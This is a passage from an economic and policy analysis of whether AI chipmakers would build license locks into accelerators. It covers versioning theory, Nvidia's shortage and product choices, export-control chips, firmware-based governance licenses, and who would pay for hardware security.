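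The U.S. Department of Justice later explained that the first two terms were meant to create a market in used IBM machines. IBM could still offer the short leases that Coase's argument supports, but customers could now buy a machine and resell it. A similar order might let a chipmaker sell one-year licenses as long as it also offered permanent ones at a comparable price.

Waldman supports the government's action against IBM but warns that a company required to sell its machines may respond by making them less durable. In *Justice Department Agrees to Terminate Last Provisions of IBM Consent Decree* (1996), the government announced it would phase out the decree's remaining terms over five years because competition in the computer industry had changed.

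The decree applied only to IBM and its subsidiaries, so it doesn't require other chipmakers to sell permanent licenses. A chipmaker might also defend a refusal to renew a license by citing a 2000 appeals court ruling that Orbach describes. The court held that a company doesn't violate antitrust law by refusing to sell or license complementary goods that its intellectual property protects.

### When a regulator controls renewal

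A governance license also expires, but its expiry doesn't bring the chipmaker rental income. Suppose a regulator renews the license at no charge for every owner who follows the rules. In the two-year example, customers can then keep using their machines in the second year without paying the company again. The company is still tempted to cut its price, so it earns $4,500, the same as without the license.

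A chipmaker may earn less from a license that expires, because customers can't be sure of renewal. A customer who values the second year's use at $60 and expects a 10 percent chance of being refused renewal will pay $6 less for the machine.

The regulator could affect resale by deciding who may run a used chip. If it turned away many second-hand buyers, the chipmaker might be able to charge more for new chips, but the chipmaker wouldn't control this, and the regulator could leave the second-hand market open by readily approving new owners. The chipmaker could earn the extra $500 from renting only if it could charge for renewals or had an expiring license of its own, no matter who held the keys to the governance license.

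## Does the theory predict license locks on AI accelerators?

McAfee's condition suggests that chipmakers have little commercial reason to lock most features of an AI accelerator. Buyers mostly want computing power, and slowing a chip reduces its value by about the same share for all of them. The shortage of parts in 2026 makes cheap locked versions even less attractive to sell. The main exception is the connection between chips, which is essential for training large models but matters little to someone who uses one chip at a time.

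### Why slower chips don't pay

Suppose a company runs AI models for paying customers and earns income in proportion to the number of calculations its chips perform. If the chipmaker slows a chip by 20 percent, the company earns 20 percent less from it. A company that earns half as much per calculation also loses 20 percent. This is the 80 percent case from earlier, in which McAfee showed that a second version isn't worth selling.

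The owner's running costs make a slower chip even less suitable for versioning. Suppose a chip earns $1,100 for a high-value buyer and $500 for a low-value one, and each spends $100 on power and space. The chip is then worth $1,000 to the first and $400 to the second. A slower chip that earns them $880 and $400 but needs the same power and space is worth $780 and $300. High-value buyers keep 78 percent of the chip's value and low-value buyers keep only 75 percent, but the chipmaker needs low-value buyers to keep the larger share.

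Large customers can also combine slower chips. If the work is easy to divide, five chips running at 80 percent speed do as much as four full-speed ones. If a chipmaker priced the slower chip well below 80 percent of the full price, its largest customers would therefore buy it instead of the full-speed chip. The extra power and space the slower chips need would discourage them only a little.

For some buyers, doubling a chip's speed more than doubles its value, because they need each answer quickly. A vendor could separate these buyers from others by also selling a version of the chip that is slower at everything, but Nvidia serves them with a separate system, Groq 3 LPX. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that this system produces text nearly four times as fast as the next best alternative.

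### What a shortage does to the calculation

In the original worked example, adding the locked chip at $350 raises profit by $22,500 when each chip costs $100. But if the silicon, memory and packaging in each chip could instead go into another product that earns $150 of profit, the marginal cost rises to $250, and adding the locked chip doesn't raise profit.

| Marginal cost of a chip | Profit from the full chip only | Profit from both versions | Gain from locking |
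|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90,000 | $112,500 | $22,500 |
| $200 | $80,000 | $87,500 | $7,500 |
| $250 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| $300 | $70,000 | $62,500 | −$7,500 |

With c as the marginal cost, the gain is

150 × (350 − c) − 15,000

The margin on the 150 new buyers shrinks as cost rises, but the $15,000 discount to high-value buyers doesn't.

The other product could be a full chip. If the chipmaker can make only 80 chips and 100 buyers would each pay $1,000 for a full one, every locked chip it sells for $350 replaces a full chip it could have sold for $1,000.

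Nvidia, which makes most of the accelerators that companies buy, seems to be close to that position. On the August 2026 call, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said every cloud Nvidia supplies was using all of its Nvidia hardware. She expected revenue to grow about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and said customers' forecasts implied faster growth than Nvidia could supply. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year.

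Memory is a large part of the problem. Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" and said prices were heading higher. Nvidia has responded by promising to buy far more from its suppliers:

- In January 2026, Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put its supply commitments at $95.2 billion.
- By July they had reached $279 billion, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier. According to 권 and 황 (2026), in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"*, most of the increase was to secure memory for the next several years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives the memory share in its headline.
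- By October they were $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Nvidia's profit margins show that it has the market power that versioning requires. In the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $24.1 billion, so customers paid about $4 for every $1 that the products cost to supply. In the next quarter, Nvidia kept 74.8 percent of its revenue after those costs. But these margins overstate how much room Nvidia has for a cheaper version, because accounting costs leave out the profit Nvidia could have made by using the same parts in full chips, and high margins make that lost profit larger.

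The true marginal cost may still be less than the price of a full chip. If Nvidia raised prices until no customer was waiting, it could sell another full chip only by cutting the price slightly, so diverting a chip to a locked version would cost it less than a full-price sale. Nvidia is moving in that direction, with price increases that Kress said would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, links the new pricing to rising costs. Nvidia's accounts don't show how much it would earn from one more chip, so outsiders can't check whether it has passed the equivalent of the $250 limit, though the evidence makes this likely.

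Some cheap versions can still make sense during a shortage. A chip with less memory uses less of a scarce part, so it may be worth making even when a locked chip with full memory isn't. Vendors can also save money by using defective chips for the cheap version, but they save less than they would with ordinary processors, because a defective accelerator still needs memory and packaging.

The argument also applies only to cheap locked chips, because charging customers extra for software or renewals on chips they already own uses no additional silicon or memory.

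### Selling to customers you know

Versioning is for sellers that can't tell their buyers apart, but Nvidia knows a lot about its main customers. According to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*, three direct customers provided 16, 15 and 13 percent of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. Nvidia's *Segment Information* shows that one direct customer provided 22 percent in the previous year. Some direct customers are distributors or companies that build servers for others, so these figures don't show exactly who uses the chips. But the largest cloud companies and similar operators, which Nvidia groups as "hyperscale", accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in October.

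When Nvidia sells 2 million accelerators to Amazon's cloud business in one agreement, it can find out what Amazon wants by negotiating, so it doesn't need a menu of locked chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the prices in these contracts, so there is no direct evidence that it charges some customers more than others for the same chip, but it does vary other terms. Kress said that Nvidia had given some large buyers longer to pay, invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies, and agreed to support the credit of one of them. Such terms can make the same chip cheaper for one customer than for another, though they also have other purposes, such as helping fast-growing customers borrow.

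One of these arrangements comes close to charging customers according to what a chip is worth to them. Nvidia guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of a data center, which helps them get loans. In return, it receives a share of their rental revenue above that minimum. Kress said Nvidia would "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

Revenue sharing could earn the chipmaker in the worked example slightly more than a lock does. Suppose it charged $400 for every full chip, plus two-thirds of whatever the buyer earned from it above $400. A high-value buyer who earned $1,000 would pay $800, and a low-value buyer who earned $400 would pay $400. With a production cost of $100 per chip, the chipmaker would make $115,000, compared with $112,500 with a lock, and every buyer would have a full chip. But high-value buyers would prefer to pay a fixed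 price if they could. Nvidia offers revenue sharing to companies that need help with financing, and Kress expected it to bring in billions of dollars only over the medium to long term, so it is still a small part of the business.

Hourly rental serves the small users who might otherwise buy a cheap locked chip. A university group that needs an accelerator for only 100 hours a year would pay very little to own one. At a hypothetical rate of $3 an hour, it can rent a full chip for $300, and other customers can use the chip for the rest of the year. Renters who use more hours pay more. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026) notes that cloud companies already meter usage for billing, so nobody has to add a meter to the chip.

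Rental doesn't separate two customers who use the same number of hours but value them differently. Cloud companies can separate them without locking hardware, and many do so by selling cheaper time that they can interrupt when another customer wants the machine. Interruptions are a bigger problem for a company serving the public than for someone whose job can restart overnight, so the interruptible time is a damaged version of the regular service. The cloud company can create it with software and withdraw it whenever demand rises.

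### The connection between chips

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results repeatedly. Suppose each chip calculates for 60 milliseconds and then exchanges 36 gigabytes of data. At 900 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 40 milliseconds, so each training step takes 100 milliseconds. At 400 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 90 milliseconds and each step takes 150 milliseconds. The slower connection cuts the speed of training by a third, but it wouldn't affect someone using a single chip, because each chip still calculates as fast as before.

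A chip with a restricted connection is close to McAfee's ideal worse version. Suppose the restriction reduces the chip's value from $1,000 to $500 for high-value buyers, who train large models, and leaves it worth $400 to low-value buyers. The chipmaker can sell the restricted chip for $400 and the full one for $900. If each chip costs $100 to make, the chipmaker earns $125,000. The restriction also makes it harder for large customers to buy many cheap chips and combine them, which was one of the problems with selling slow chips.

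In a shortage, even this lock becomes unprofitable once marginal cost passes about $333. A perfect lock would become unprofitable at $400, because low-value buyers won't pay more than that for any version.

Fewer buyers can also do without fast connections than the example suggests. Many models are too large for one chip's memory, so companies often need several connected chips just to run them. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 accelerators in a rack. Blackwood (2026) argues in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the design of connections and packaging now matters as much as the speed of the chips. Small companies and research groups would probably lose least from a restriction, but many of them rent chips instead of buying them.

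Nvidia already has ways to charge for connections without a license lock. It sells the switches and other networking equipment that join accelerators, and this business grew by 18 percent in the quarter that ended in July. Customers building large clusters need more of this equipment, so they pay Nvidia more. Nvidia has also sold the H100, an accelerator it announced in 2022, as both a module and a card. The module connects to seven others at 900 gigabytes a second, while the card connects directly to one other at 600. The card is also slower and uses less power, so it is a different product rather than a pure damaged good. These choices probably help Nvidia earn more from customers who train large models, but they also have obvious engineering purposes.

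If a chipmaker did restrict connections, a license lock would beat a permanent cut only if enough customers upgraded later. But accelerators tend to need less connection speed as they age. A company may train models on its newest chips and then, when better ones arrive, use the old chips to run finished models, which often requires less communication, so few owners would want to buy faster connections for an aging chip. A license that expires might suit them better, since they could pay for fast connections for two years and then stop.

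Locks could also make chips worse collateral. Kress told investors that Nvidia's support for AI companies carried limited risk because other customers could use the same hardware if the original buyer failed. A chip with restricted connections is harder to reuse, unless the next owner can easily get a license. A chipmaker that helps finance its customers therefore has a reason to keep its chips easy for other customers to reuse.

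### Fixed sets

Some governance proposals would restrict the same feature. In a 2024 working paper, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip would communicate quickly with a chosen group of other chips and only slowly with anything outside it. A customer could use one group normally but would struggle to join many groups into a machine for training the largest models.

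Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each fixed set contains 64 chips. One set would need about 38 years to do the same work. Connecting 157 sets would provide enough chips, but the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes fixed sets and limits on bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data, among ways to prevent unauthorized training. Its draft rule would certify chips that become much less useful for training when they reach a forbidden destination. It suggests that a regulator could bring this about by revoking an operating license and restricting the chip's connections. A fixed set doesn't itself need a license, though. The manufacturer could choose the group permanently before sale.

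The proposal and the commercial theory support the same feature for similar reasons. A regulator wants to stop large training runs without disrupting small users, and a seller wants a version that small customers will accept and large ones will reject. A fixed set of 64 chips would probably meet all the needs of many small companies, so it would be a better commercial product than a chip with every connection slowed.

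A fixed set does little to stop someone from running many copies of a finished model, because separate copies don't need to communicate much. It is also vulnerable to training methods that exchange data less often. Tang and Tran describe a similar problem with limits on cloud use. Members of their working group thought that if a customer could divide a job among about ten clusters, the limit might have to be ten times lower. A regulator might have to shrink fixed sets for the same reason, and smaller sets would be less useful to ordinary customers.

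### Gaming cards in the data center

Nvidia's clearest damaged goods are gaming cards. It used the same chip design for the GeForce RTX 4090, launched for gamers in 2022 at $1,599, and the professional RTX 6000 Ada, which cost about $6,800. The professional card has 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24 and about 11 percent more working cores. But according to Nvidia's specifications, it is 2.2 times as fast at a kind of arithmetic common in AI training, multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results with 32-bit precision.

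The additional cores can't explain that difference, because the gaming card runs this arithmetic at half the rate of a less precise kind, while the professional card runs both at the same rate. Nvidia most likely restricted it on purpose. The arithmetic is useful to AI developers but of little use to most gamers, so the restriction fits McAfee's condition well. Nvidia also left out NVLink, its fast connection between chips, which the previous top gaming card had. Both choices help protect sales of more expensive products, though it is an inference that Nvidia made them for that reason.

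The difference in memory adds real cost, so disabled features account for only part of the price gap. Nvidia's largest data-center accelerators are less like damaged goods, because they have their own chip designs and use faster, more expensive memory. Data centers provide about 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Blackwood, so the company sells enough of these chips to pay for separate designs.

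Nvidia also uses a contract to separate the two markets. In late 2017, it changed the license for its GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use the card, to prohibit use in data centers except for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Nothing in the chip enforces this. The restriction works mainly against large companies, which can't easily hide thousands of gaming cards and have more to lose from a dispute with Nvidia. Those are the customers Nvidia most wants to keep from buying the cheaper cards, so a contract may work nearly as well as a lock for this purpose.

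### The mining limit

In 2021, Nvidia restricted mining too. High cryptocurrency prices had led miners to buy so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find them in shops. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with software that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the main currency mined with graphics cards, and cut the mining speed by about half. It later added the limit to other gaming cards. It also introduced a separate line of mining cards that couldn't display graphics.

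Halving a card's mining speed made it much less valuable to miners but left it just as good for gamers, so the limit was close to an ideal crimp. The mining cards also fit the theory's prediction for a shortage. Nvidia said that they used chips that didn't meet its standards for gaming cards, so selling them to miners didn't reduce the supply for gamers. If that is true, the mining cards had a low marginal cost even when good chips were scarce.

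Nvidia said it wanted to get cards to gamers, and it may not have been trying to charge miners more. It may also have wanted to avoid a flood of used gaming cards when mining became unprofitable. Gamers can't use a mining card with no display output, so it can't compete with new gaming cards when miners resell it. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these motives, all of which would have favoured the same design.

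The limit was hard to maintain. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it from the RTX 3060, and in 2022 developers of mining software found ways around the limit. It lost most of its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

The mining limit's software had to detect one kind of calculation among many. Petrie thinks a governance license that only turns a chip on or off would probably be easier to build, because it doesn't need to tell different kinds of work apart. The mining limit is therefore a better precedent for restricting particular uses of a chip than for a license that a chip needs in order to run at all.

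### Subscriptions for each chip

Nvidia's closest equivalent to a feature license for accelerators is AI Enterprise, a subscription that provides tested software and technical support. It has had a list price of $4,500 a year for each accelerator. Customers who don't subscribe can still use the whole chip with other software.

This is a kind of versioning, but the customers who pay for it aren't necessarily those who value computing power most. A leading AI company has its own engineers and may not need the package, while a bank with a few servers may want the support. Nvidia can therefore earn more from small customers who aren't very sensitive to price. It can also sell more subscriptions when parts are scarce, because another subscription doesn't require another chip.

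A second product, Nvidia's virtual GPU software, is more like a lock. It lets several virtual machines share one physical chip. Each virtual machine has to obtain a license, and the software reduces its performance if it doesn't. The restriction is in software that the customer chooses to install, so someone who uses the chip directly doesn't need the license. Even so, the product shows that Nvidia can run a system that issues licenses and slows down users who lack them.

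### Chips made for export rules

Nvidia has also sold weaker accelerators in China, but American export rules determined which features it cut. These are the published figures for the versions with the fastest connections:

| Chip | Main market | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Connection to other chips (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | General | 312 | 600 |
| A800 | China, from 2022 | 312 | 400 |
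| H100 | General | 989 | 900 |
| H800 | China, from 2023 | 989 | 400 |
| H20 | China, from 2024 | 148 | 900 |

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high computing speed with a connection of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept their computing speed for AI but had slower connections. In October 2023, the government dropped the connection test and based the limits on computing power, partly relative to chip size. Nvidia's H20 then restored the fast connection and cut computing speed to about 15 percent of the H100's.

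Chinese customers' needs can't have changed that completely in a year, so the rules must explain the switch. The H20 also scored 2,368 on the government's main measure of computing power, just below one of the thresholds, 2,400. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the chip as custom-designed for the Chinese market, and Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it was six times less powerful than the H200, an improved version of the H100.

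These chips are physically similar to damaged goods, but the economics are different. Chinese customers couldn't legally buy the full version, so Nvidia didn't have to discount it to stop them from choosing the cheaper one. Suppose the chipmaker in the worked example finds 50 foreign buyers who may legally buy only the locked chip and would each pay $350 for it. Selling to them is profitable if the marginal cost is below $350, as long as the chips don't return to the home market. McAfee's condition doesn't apply, because these buyers aren't choosing between two versions.

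The A800 and H800 provide some evidence about how well slowing the connections between chips works as a restriction. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its 2024 technical report. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while they exchanged data. Working around the slower connections took effort and some computing capacity, but DeepSeek still trained a leading model. A seller or regulator that wanted to deter such customers would need a much tighter limit than 400 gigabytes a second.

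In January 2026, the US government began considering applications to sell the H200 to China. Tang and Tran report that applicants must certify that these exports won't materially delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American users. The conditions are based on the premise that each exported chip takes the place of one an American customer could have had. During a shortage, a locked chip likewise takes the place of one that another customer could have had. In the quarter ending in July, H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and Kress said that they lowered its profit margin. She said Nvidia left Chinese sales out of its forecasts because of geopolitical uncertainty, so the small volume isn't good evidence that Nvidia preferred to use the parts elsewhere.

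## Could commercial licensing pay for governance licensing?

Commercial licensing could probably pay for only a small part of governance licensing. The case for expecting more rests on three claims:

1. Feature licenses and governance licenses need the same parts on the chip.
2. Chipmakers already build those parts because they make money from them.
3. A regulator could therefore add governance licenses cheaply.

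Intel On Demand, which sold feature licenses for Xeon processors, suggests that commercial and governance licensing need much the same parts. But chipmakers build the most important of these parts for reasons unrelated to feature licenses. A lock that protects a vendor's revenue may also be far too weak for a regulator, and someone other than the vendor would have to pay for a stronger one.

### How Petrie's design works

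Petrie set out to design the simplest governance license that could work on chips companies already own. The design changes only the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

The license is a small file containing the number of one particular chip, an allowance of clock cycles and a license number. The regulator signs the file, and the firmware contains the key for checking the signature. The chip then follows these steps:

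1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the license, that the license names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If no license passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records the license number, so that nobody can use the same license twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
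5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

An owner could load several licenses in advance so that the chip doesn't stop in the middle of a job. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been in use.

The most awkward part is the permanent record, which Petrie suggests keeping in the chip's eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Suppose it has 100 and each license uses one. The average license would then have to cover about 18 days for the chip to last five years. Turning the chip off also erases any remaining allowance, so every restart uses another license. An owner who restarted the chip once a week would run out of fuses in less than two years, however large the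 allowances were.

Petrie also describes a version that needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs that request. An old license won't work because it contains the wrong number, but the owner has to get a reply from the regulator after every restart.

Petrie estimates that a basic version would take about three months to develop and a more robust one about six. Nvidia's H100 may already have the necessary hardware. According to its product brief, the chip verifies its firmware and prevents rollback to older versions, so it must have some secure permanent memory.

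### The same parts in Intel On Demand

On Demand has an equivalent for most of these parts. According to *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), an administrator activates a feature by loading a key into the processor's permanent memory and then a license, which the processor checks with that key before changing its configuration.

| Part | Petrie's governance license | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|
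| Chip the license names | Device number | Processor inventory number |
| What the license grants | An allowance of clock cycles for the whole chip | A list of features, either bought once or metered |
| Key that checks the signature | In the firmware | Loaded by an administrator |
| Record of licenses | Highest license number used so far | Stored licenses and a count that only goes up |
| Meter | Counts clock cycles down to zero | Counts time upwards, normally in seconds |
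| Evidence for outsiders | Signed report of firmware version and license use (recommended) | Signed reports of licenses and metered use |
| When the allowance runs out | The chip halts | The documented license has no allowance |

Commercial and governance meters have different purposes. Intel used its meter to calculate bills. Intel documents no limit at which the processor would switch off a metered feature, and the license format has no field for an expiry date. A company that isn't paid can send a reminder or sue, so it doesn't need the processor to enforce the bill, but a regulator who wants to stop a smuggled chip has no such alternative.

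Adding a limit would be fairly simple, but On Demand is also designed for customers who seldom install licenses. The processor accepts only a few licenses between restarts, and it reports when its license memory has reached 50, 75 and 90 percent of the updates it can take. These restrictions, and the restart that each new feature requires, are acceptable for features bought once. A governance license that lasted 12 days would need about 30 renewals a year, and with Petrie's meter the owner would lose any remaining time at each restart.

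Other differences favour sharing. Because an administrator loads On Demand's key after manufacture, a chipmaker might be able to add a regulator's key in the same way. A company that sells feature licenses also has a database of its chips and a system for delivering licenses to customers. Petrie suggests that once a regulator has approved governance licenses, chipmakers could distribute them from their existing servers, so the regulator would not have to build its own.

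So the claim about shared parts is largely right, although a chipmaker would still have to build On Demand's functions into an AI accelerator.

### A lock in thousands of places

A later proposal has less in common with commercial licensing. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the hardware of each new accelerator. Each block would do a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and would stop working without a current license.

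A block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the license issuer, who returns a license signed for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. Because each license works only with a fresh random number, the block doesn't have to keep a record of old licenses.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about 0.5 percent of an H100. On an 800 mm² chip, that is 4 mm², which would cost $2.40 at the 60 cents per square millimetre used earlier.

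Governance licensing would require far more licenses than On Demand. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed a new license each day, the issuer would sign a billion licenses a day, or about 11,600 a second. Computers can sign licenses at that rate, but a company that sells one-time upgrades doesn't need to.

Such a company also has little reason to put thousands of locks on one chip. Petrie acknowledges that the design would need substantial work from the leading accelerator designers, could complicate the chip's layout, and might stop legitimate users if the locks had flaws. A chipmaker would take on that work and risk almost entirely for the regulator's benefit.

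### Parts that chipmakers build anyway

Petrie's firmware design depends most on secure boot, in which a chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Nvidia includes secure boot in the H100, although buyers can use the whole chip without a feature license. Customers have their own reasons to want it, since altered firmware could spy on their work or corrupt it. CNAS cites related security features in other products: Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and Apple uses hardware to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones.

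Many customers also want confidential computing, which isolates data while a chip is processing it, so a company can rent a machine without trusting its owner with the data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that Nvidia built confidential computing into the H100 and its Blackwell chips. The same hardware can help a chip produce trustworthy statements about the firmware it is running or how much computation it has done. A regulator could use those statements to decide whether to renew a license.

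Meters are common too. CNAS says that high-end AI chips already have much of the hardware needed to measure their own use.

Governance licensing could therefore use these parts even if nobody ever sold another feature license. Secure boot doesn't depend on feature licensing, so Intel's apparent decision to abandon On Demand gives chipmakers no reason to remove it, and feature licensing can't be counted as paying for it. Feature licensing might add a license format, a delivery system for licenses and a record of used ones. If Petrie's estimate of three to six months is right, the work on the chip itself is modest, so the saving is modest too.

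Demand for protection against model theft may fund more security than feature licenses would. According to CNAS, leading AI developers want better physical security and confidential computing to protect their models. A company that spent $1 billion developing a model and keeps it on rented chips has to worry that someone in the data center will open a machine and copy the model. A regulator has to worry about a smuggler with the same kind of physical access. CNAS says current protections, including those on the H100, cannot stop someone with that access, so research that helped AI developers would also help regulators.

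AI developers won't necessarily pay for everything a regulator needs, though. A developer with its own data center can protect a model with guards, cameras and careful hiring. These measures don't help a regulator that is worried about the data center's owner.

### How much security would a vendor buy?

The third claim, that regulators could add governance licenses cheaply, also assumes that a commercial lock is strong enough. Suppose that a chip "leaks" when someone uses it without the required license, and that the share of chips that leak is

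0.2 × e^(−s/20)

where s is the number of dollars spent on security for each chip. These numbers are invented. With no security, 20 percent of chips leak, and each extra dollar cuts the remaining leakage by about a twentieth.

A vendor that loses $400 on each leaked chip will add security until spending another dollar per chip saves only a dollar. That happens when leakage reaches 5 percent, because the next dollar would cut leakage by a quarter of a percentage point, and a quarter of a percent of $400 is $1. Reducing leakage to 5 percent costs about $28 a chip.

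A regulator who values the harm from each leaked chip at $40,000 can use the same rule but will stop at a much lower level of leakage.

| | Vendor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from each leaked chip | $400 | $40,000 |
| Best spending on security per chip | $28 | $120 |
| Share of chips that leak | 5% | 0.05% |
| Leaked chips in every million | 50,000 | 500 |

Spending another $92 a chip on a stronger lock would save the vendor only about $20 in lost revenue, so it would be $72 worse off. But the same $92 would prevent $1,980 of harm as the regulator counts it. Someone would have to pay the vendor at least $72 a chip for it to choose the stronger lock.

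The vendor would spend even its $28 only if it sold feature licenses, and the economics of versioning gives chipmakers little reason to lock most features of an accelerator. A vendor that sells every chip unlocked has no license revenue to lose to leaks, so it would spend nothing on the lock, and the whole $120 would have to come from elsewhere.

The gap doesn't depend much on the exact harm. If the regulator put the harm from each leak at $400,000 instead of $40,000, its best spending per chip would rise by only $46. The cost of security matters more. If it took $10 to achieve what $1 does in the example, the vendor's first dollar would save it only 40 cents, so it wouldn't buy any security, while the regulator would want to spend about $738 a chip. If strong protection turns out to be expensive, then, commercial locks could contribute nothing.

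These sums are still small compared with the price of an accelerator. A proposal by rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The $92 gap is about 0.4 percent of that, and $738 is about 3 percent. A chipmaker could afford either amount but would need a reason to spend it.

Much of the cost would probably come before the first chip was sold. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years to develop. If that work cost $200 million, it would add $100 per chip over a run of 2 million chips, but only $20 over 10 million. It may therefore be cheaper per chip to put the lock in every accelerator than to design a special version for export, and a regulator could leave the lock unused where it isn't needed.

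### Paying with access to foreign markets

CNAS proposed an "advance export market commitment", under which the US Department of Commerce would promise chipmakers that they could sell in certain foreign markets if they built in a specified set of security features. CNAS based the idea on advance market commitments, in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a new vaccine, before anyone has developed it.

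CNAS suggested that the department could promise to replace broad export controls with narrower ones aimed at particular users, or not to extend controls to more countries. It could also promise to relax its policy of normally refusing export licenses (the "presumption of denial") for lower-risk customers in China. The government would spend no money, and the chipmaker would recover its costs from the extra sales.

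In the example, putting the regulator's lock in a million chips would cost the vendor $72 million. If each extra export sale earned a profit of $15,000, the vendor could cover that cost with about 4,800 sales, less than 0.5 percent of the million chips.

The promise of new markets is less valuable during a shortage, because each exported chip replaces a sale to another customer. If foreign buyers would pay only $1,000 more per chip than other customers, the vendor would need more than 72,000 export sales to cover the cost. Nvidia may therefore not value new markets very highly now, though the current shortage might end before a new design is ready.

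The chipmaker also has to believe that the government will keep its promise. If it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of that, it needs three times as many expected sales. Recent American policy gives it reason to worry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026. A chipmaker that had begun a four-year project to comply would have lost its main reason for it within months.

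### Making export licenses conditional

The government could instead tighten controls on chips that lack security features, as CNAS recommended in December 2024. Its first example was location checks. Chips that could verify which country they were in would keep a presumption of approval for sale to places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, while other chips would face a presumption of denial. CNAS suggested that the government could later extend the scheme to governance licenses.

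rebuilding.tech worked out a version for small shipments. At the time of the proposal, a customer in many countries could receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without the seller needing an export license. The proposal would cut this to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keep the higher limit for chips that BIS had certified as secure. A certified chip could therefore bring in up to $37.5 million more in sales to each customer every year.

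If the certified locks failed, the rules would still be no looser than before. But the proposal's schedule seems optimistic. It would accept location checks after 60 days, which is plausible because existing chips can support them. It would accept limits on a chip's performance after ten months, if they were costly to remove or left evidence of tampering. CNAS had estimated that adequate hardware security would take at least 18 months.

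The two organizations also disagree about China. CNAS was willing to offer access to lower-risk Chinese customers, while rebuilding.tech would exclude China because a determined government might defeat any lock. This is a serious problem for offering market access as an incentive, because the markets American companies most want to regain may be the ones where regulators trust the locks least.

Conditional controls have a precedent. In 2016, BIS exempted certain sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. rebuilding.tech reports that all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise that they do. But customers already had reasons to want encryption. Few would choose a chip that stops working when a regulator refuses to renew its license, so a government would probably have to offer a larger reward for governance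 licenses.

### Grants, fees and mandates

Public research money could help pay for designing secure chips. CNAS recommended funding through several American programs, including DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and suggested a public competition to build secure mechanisms. It thought outside laboratories could work on shared problems such as tamper-resistant enclosures. Some measures would cost little. CNAS cites an estimate that checking a chip's location with software alone would cost less than $1 million.

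Grants are less suitable for costs that continue after the research is done, such as putting the lock in each chip, issuing licenses for years and helping customers when something goes wrong. They also don't give chipmakers a reason to sell the lock, even though they can make it cheaper.

A government could also fine chipmakers for leaks. If the vendor in the example had to pay $39,600 for each leaked chip on top of the $400 it already loses, it would choose the regulator's level of security. But the government would have to find the leaked chips. If it found only one in ten, the fine would have to be $396,000 per chip found, and chipmakers would have less reason to help look for them.

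The United States has used an export fee but didn't link it to security. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes legal analysis, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips at the same performance thresholds.

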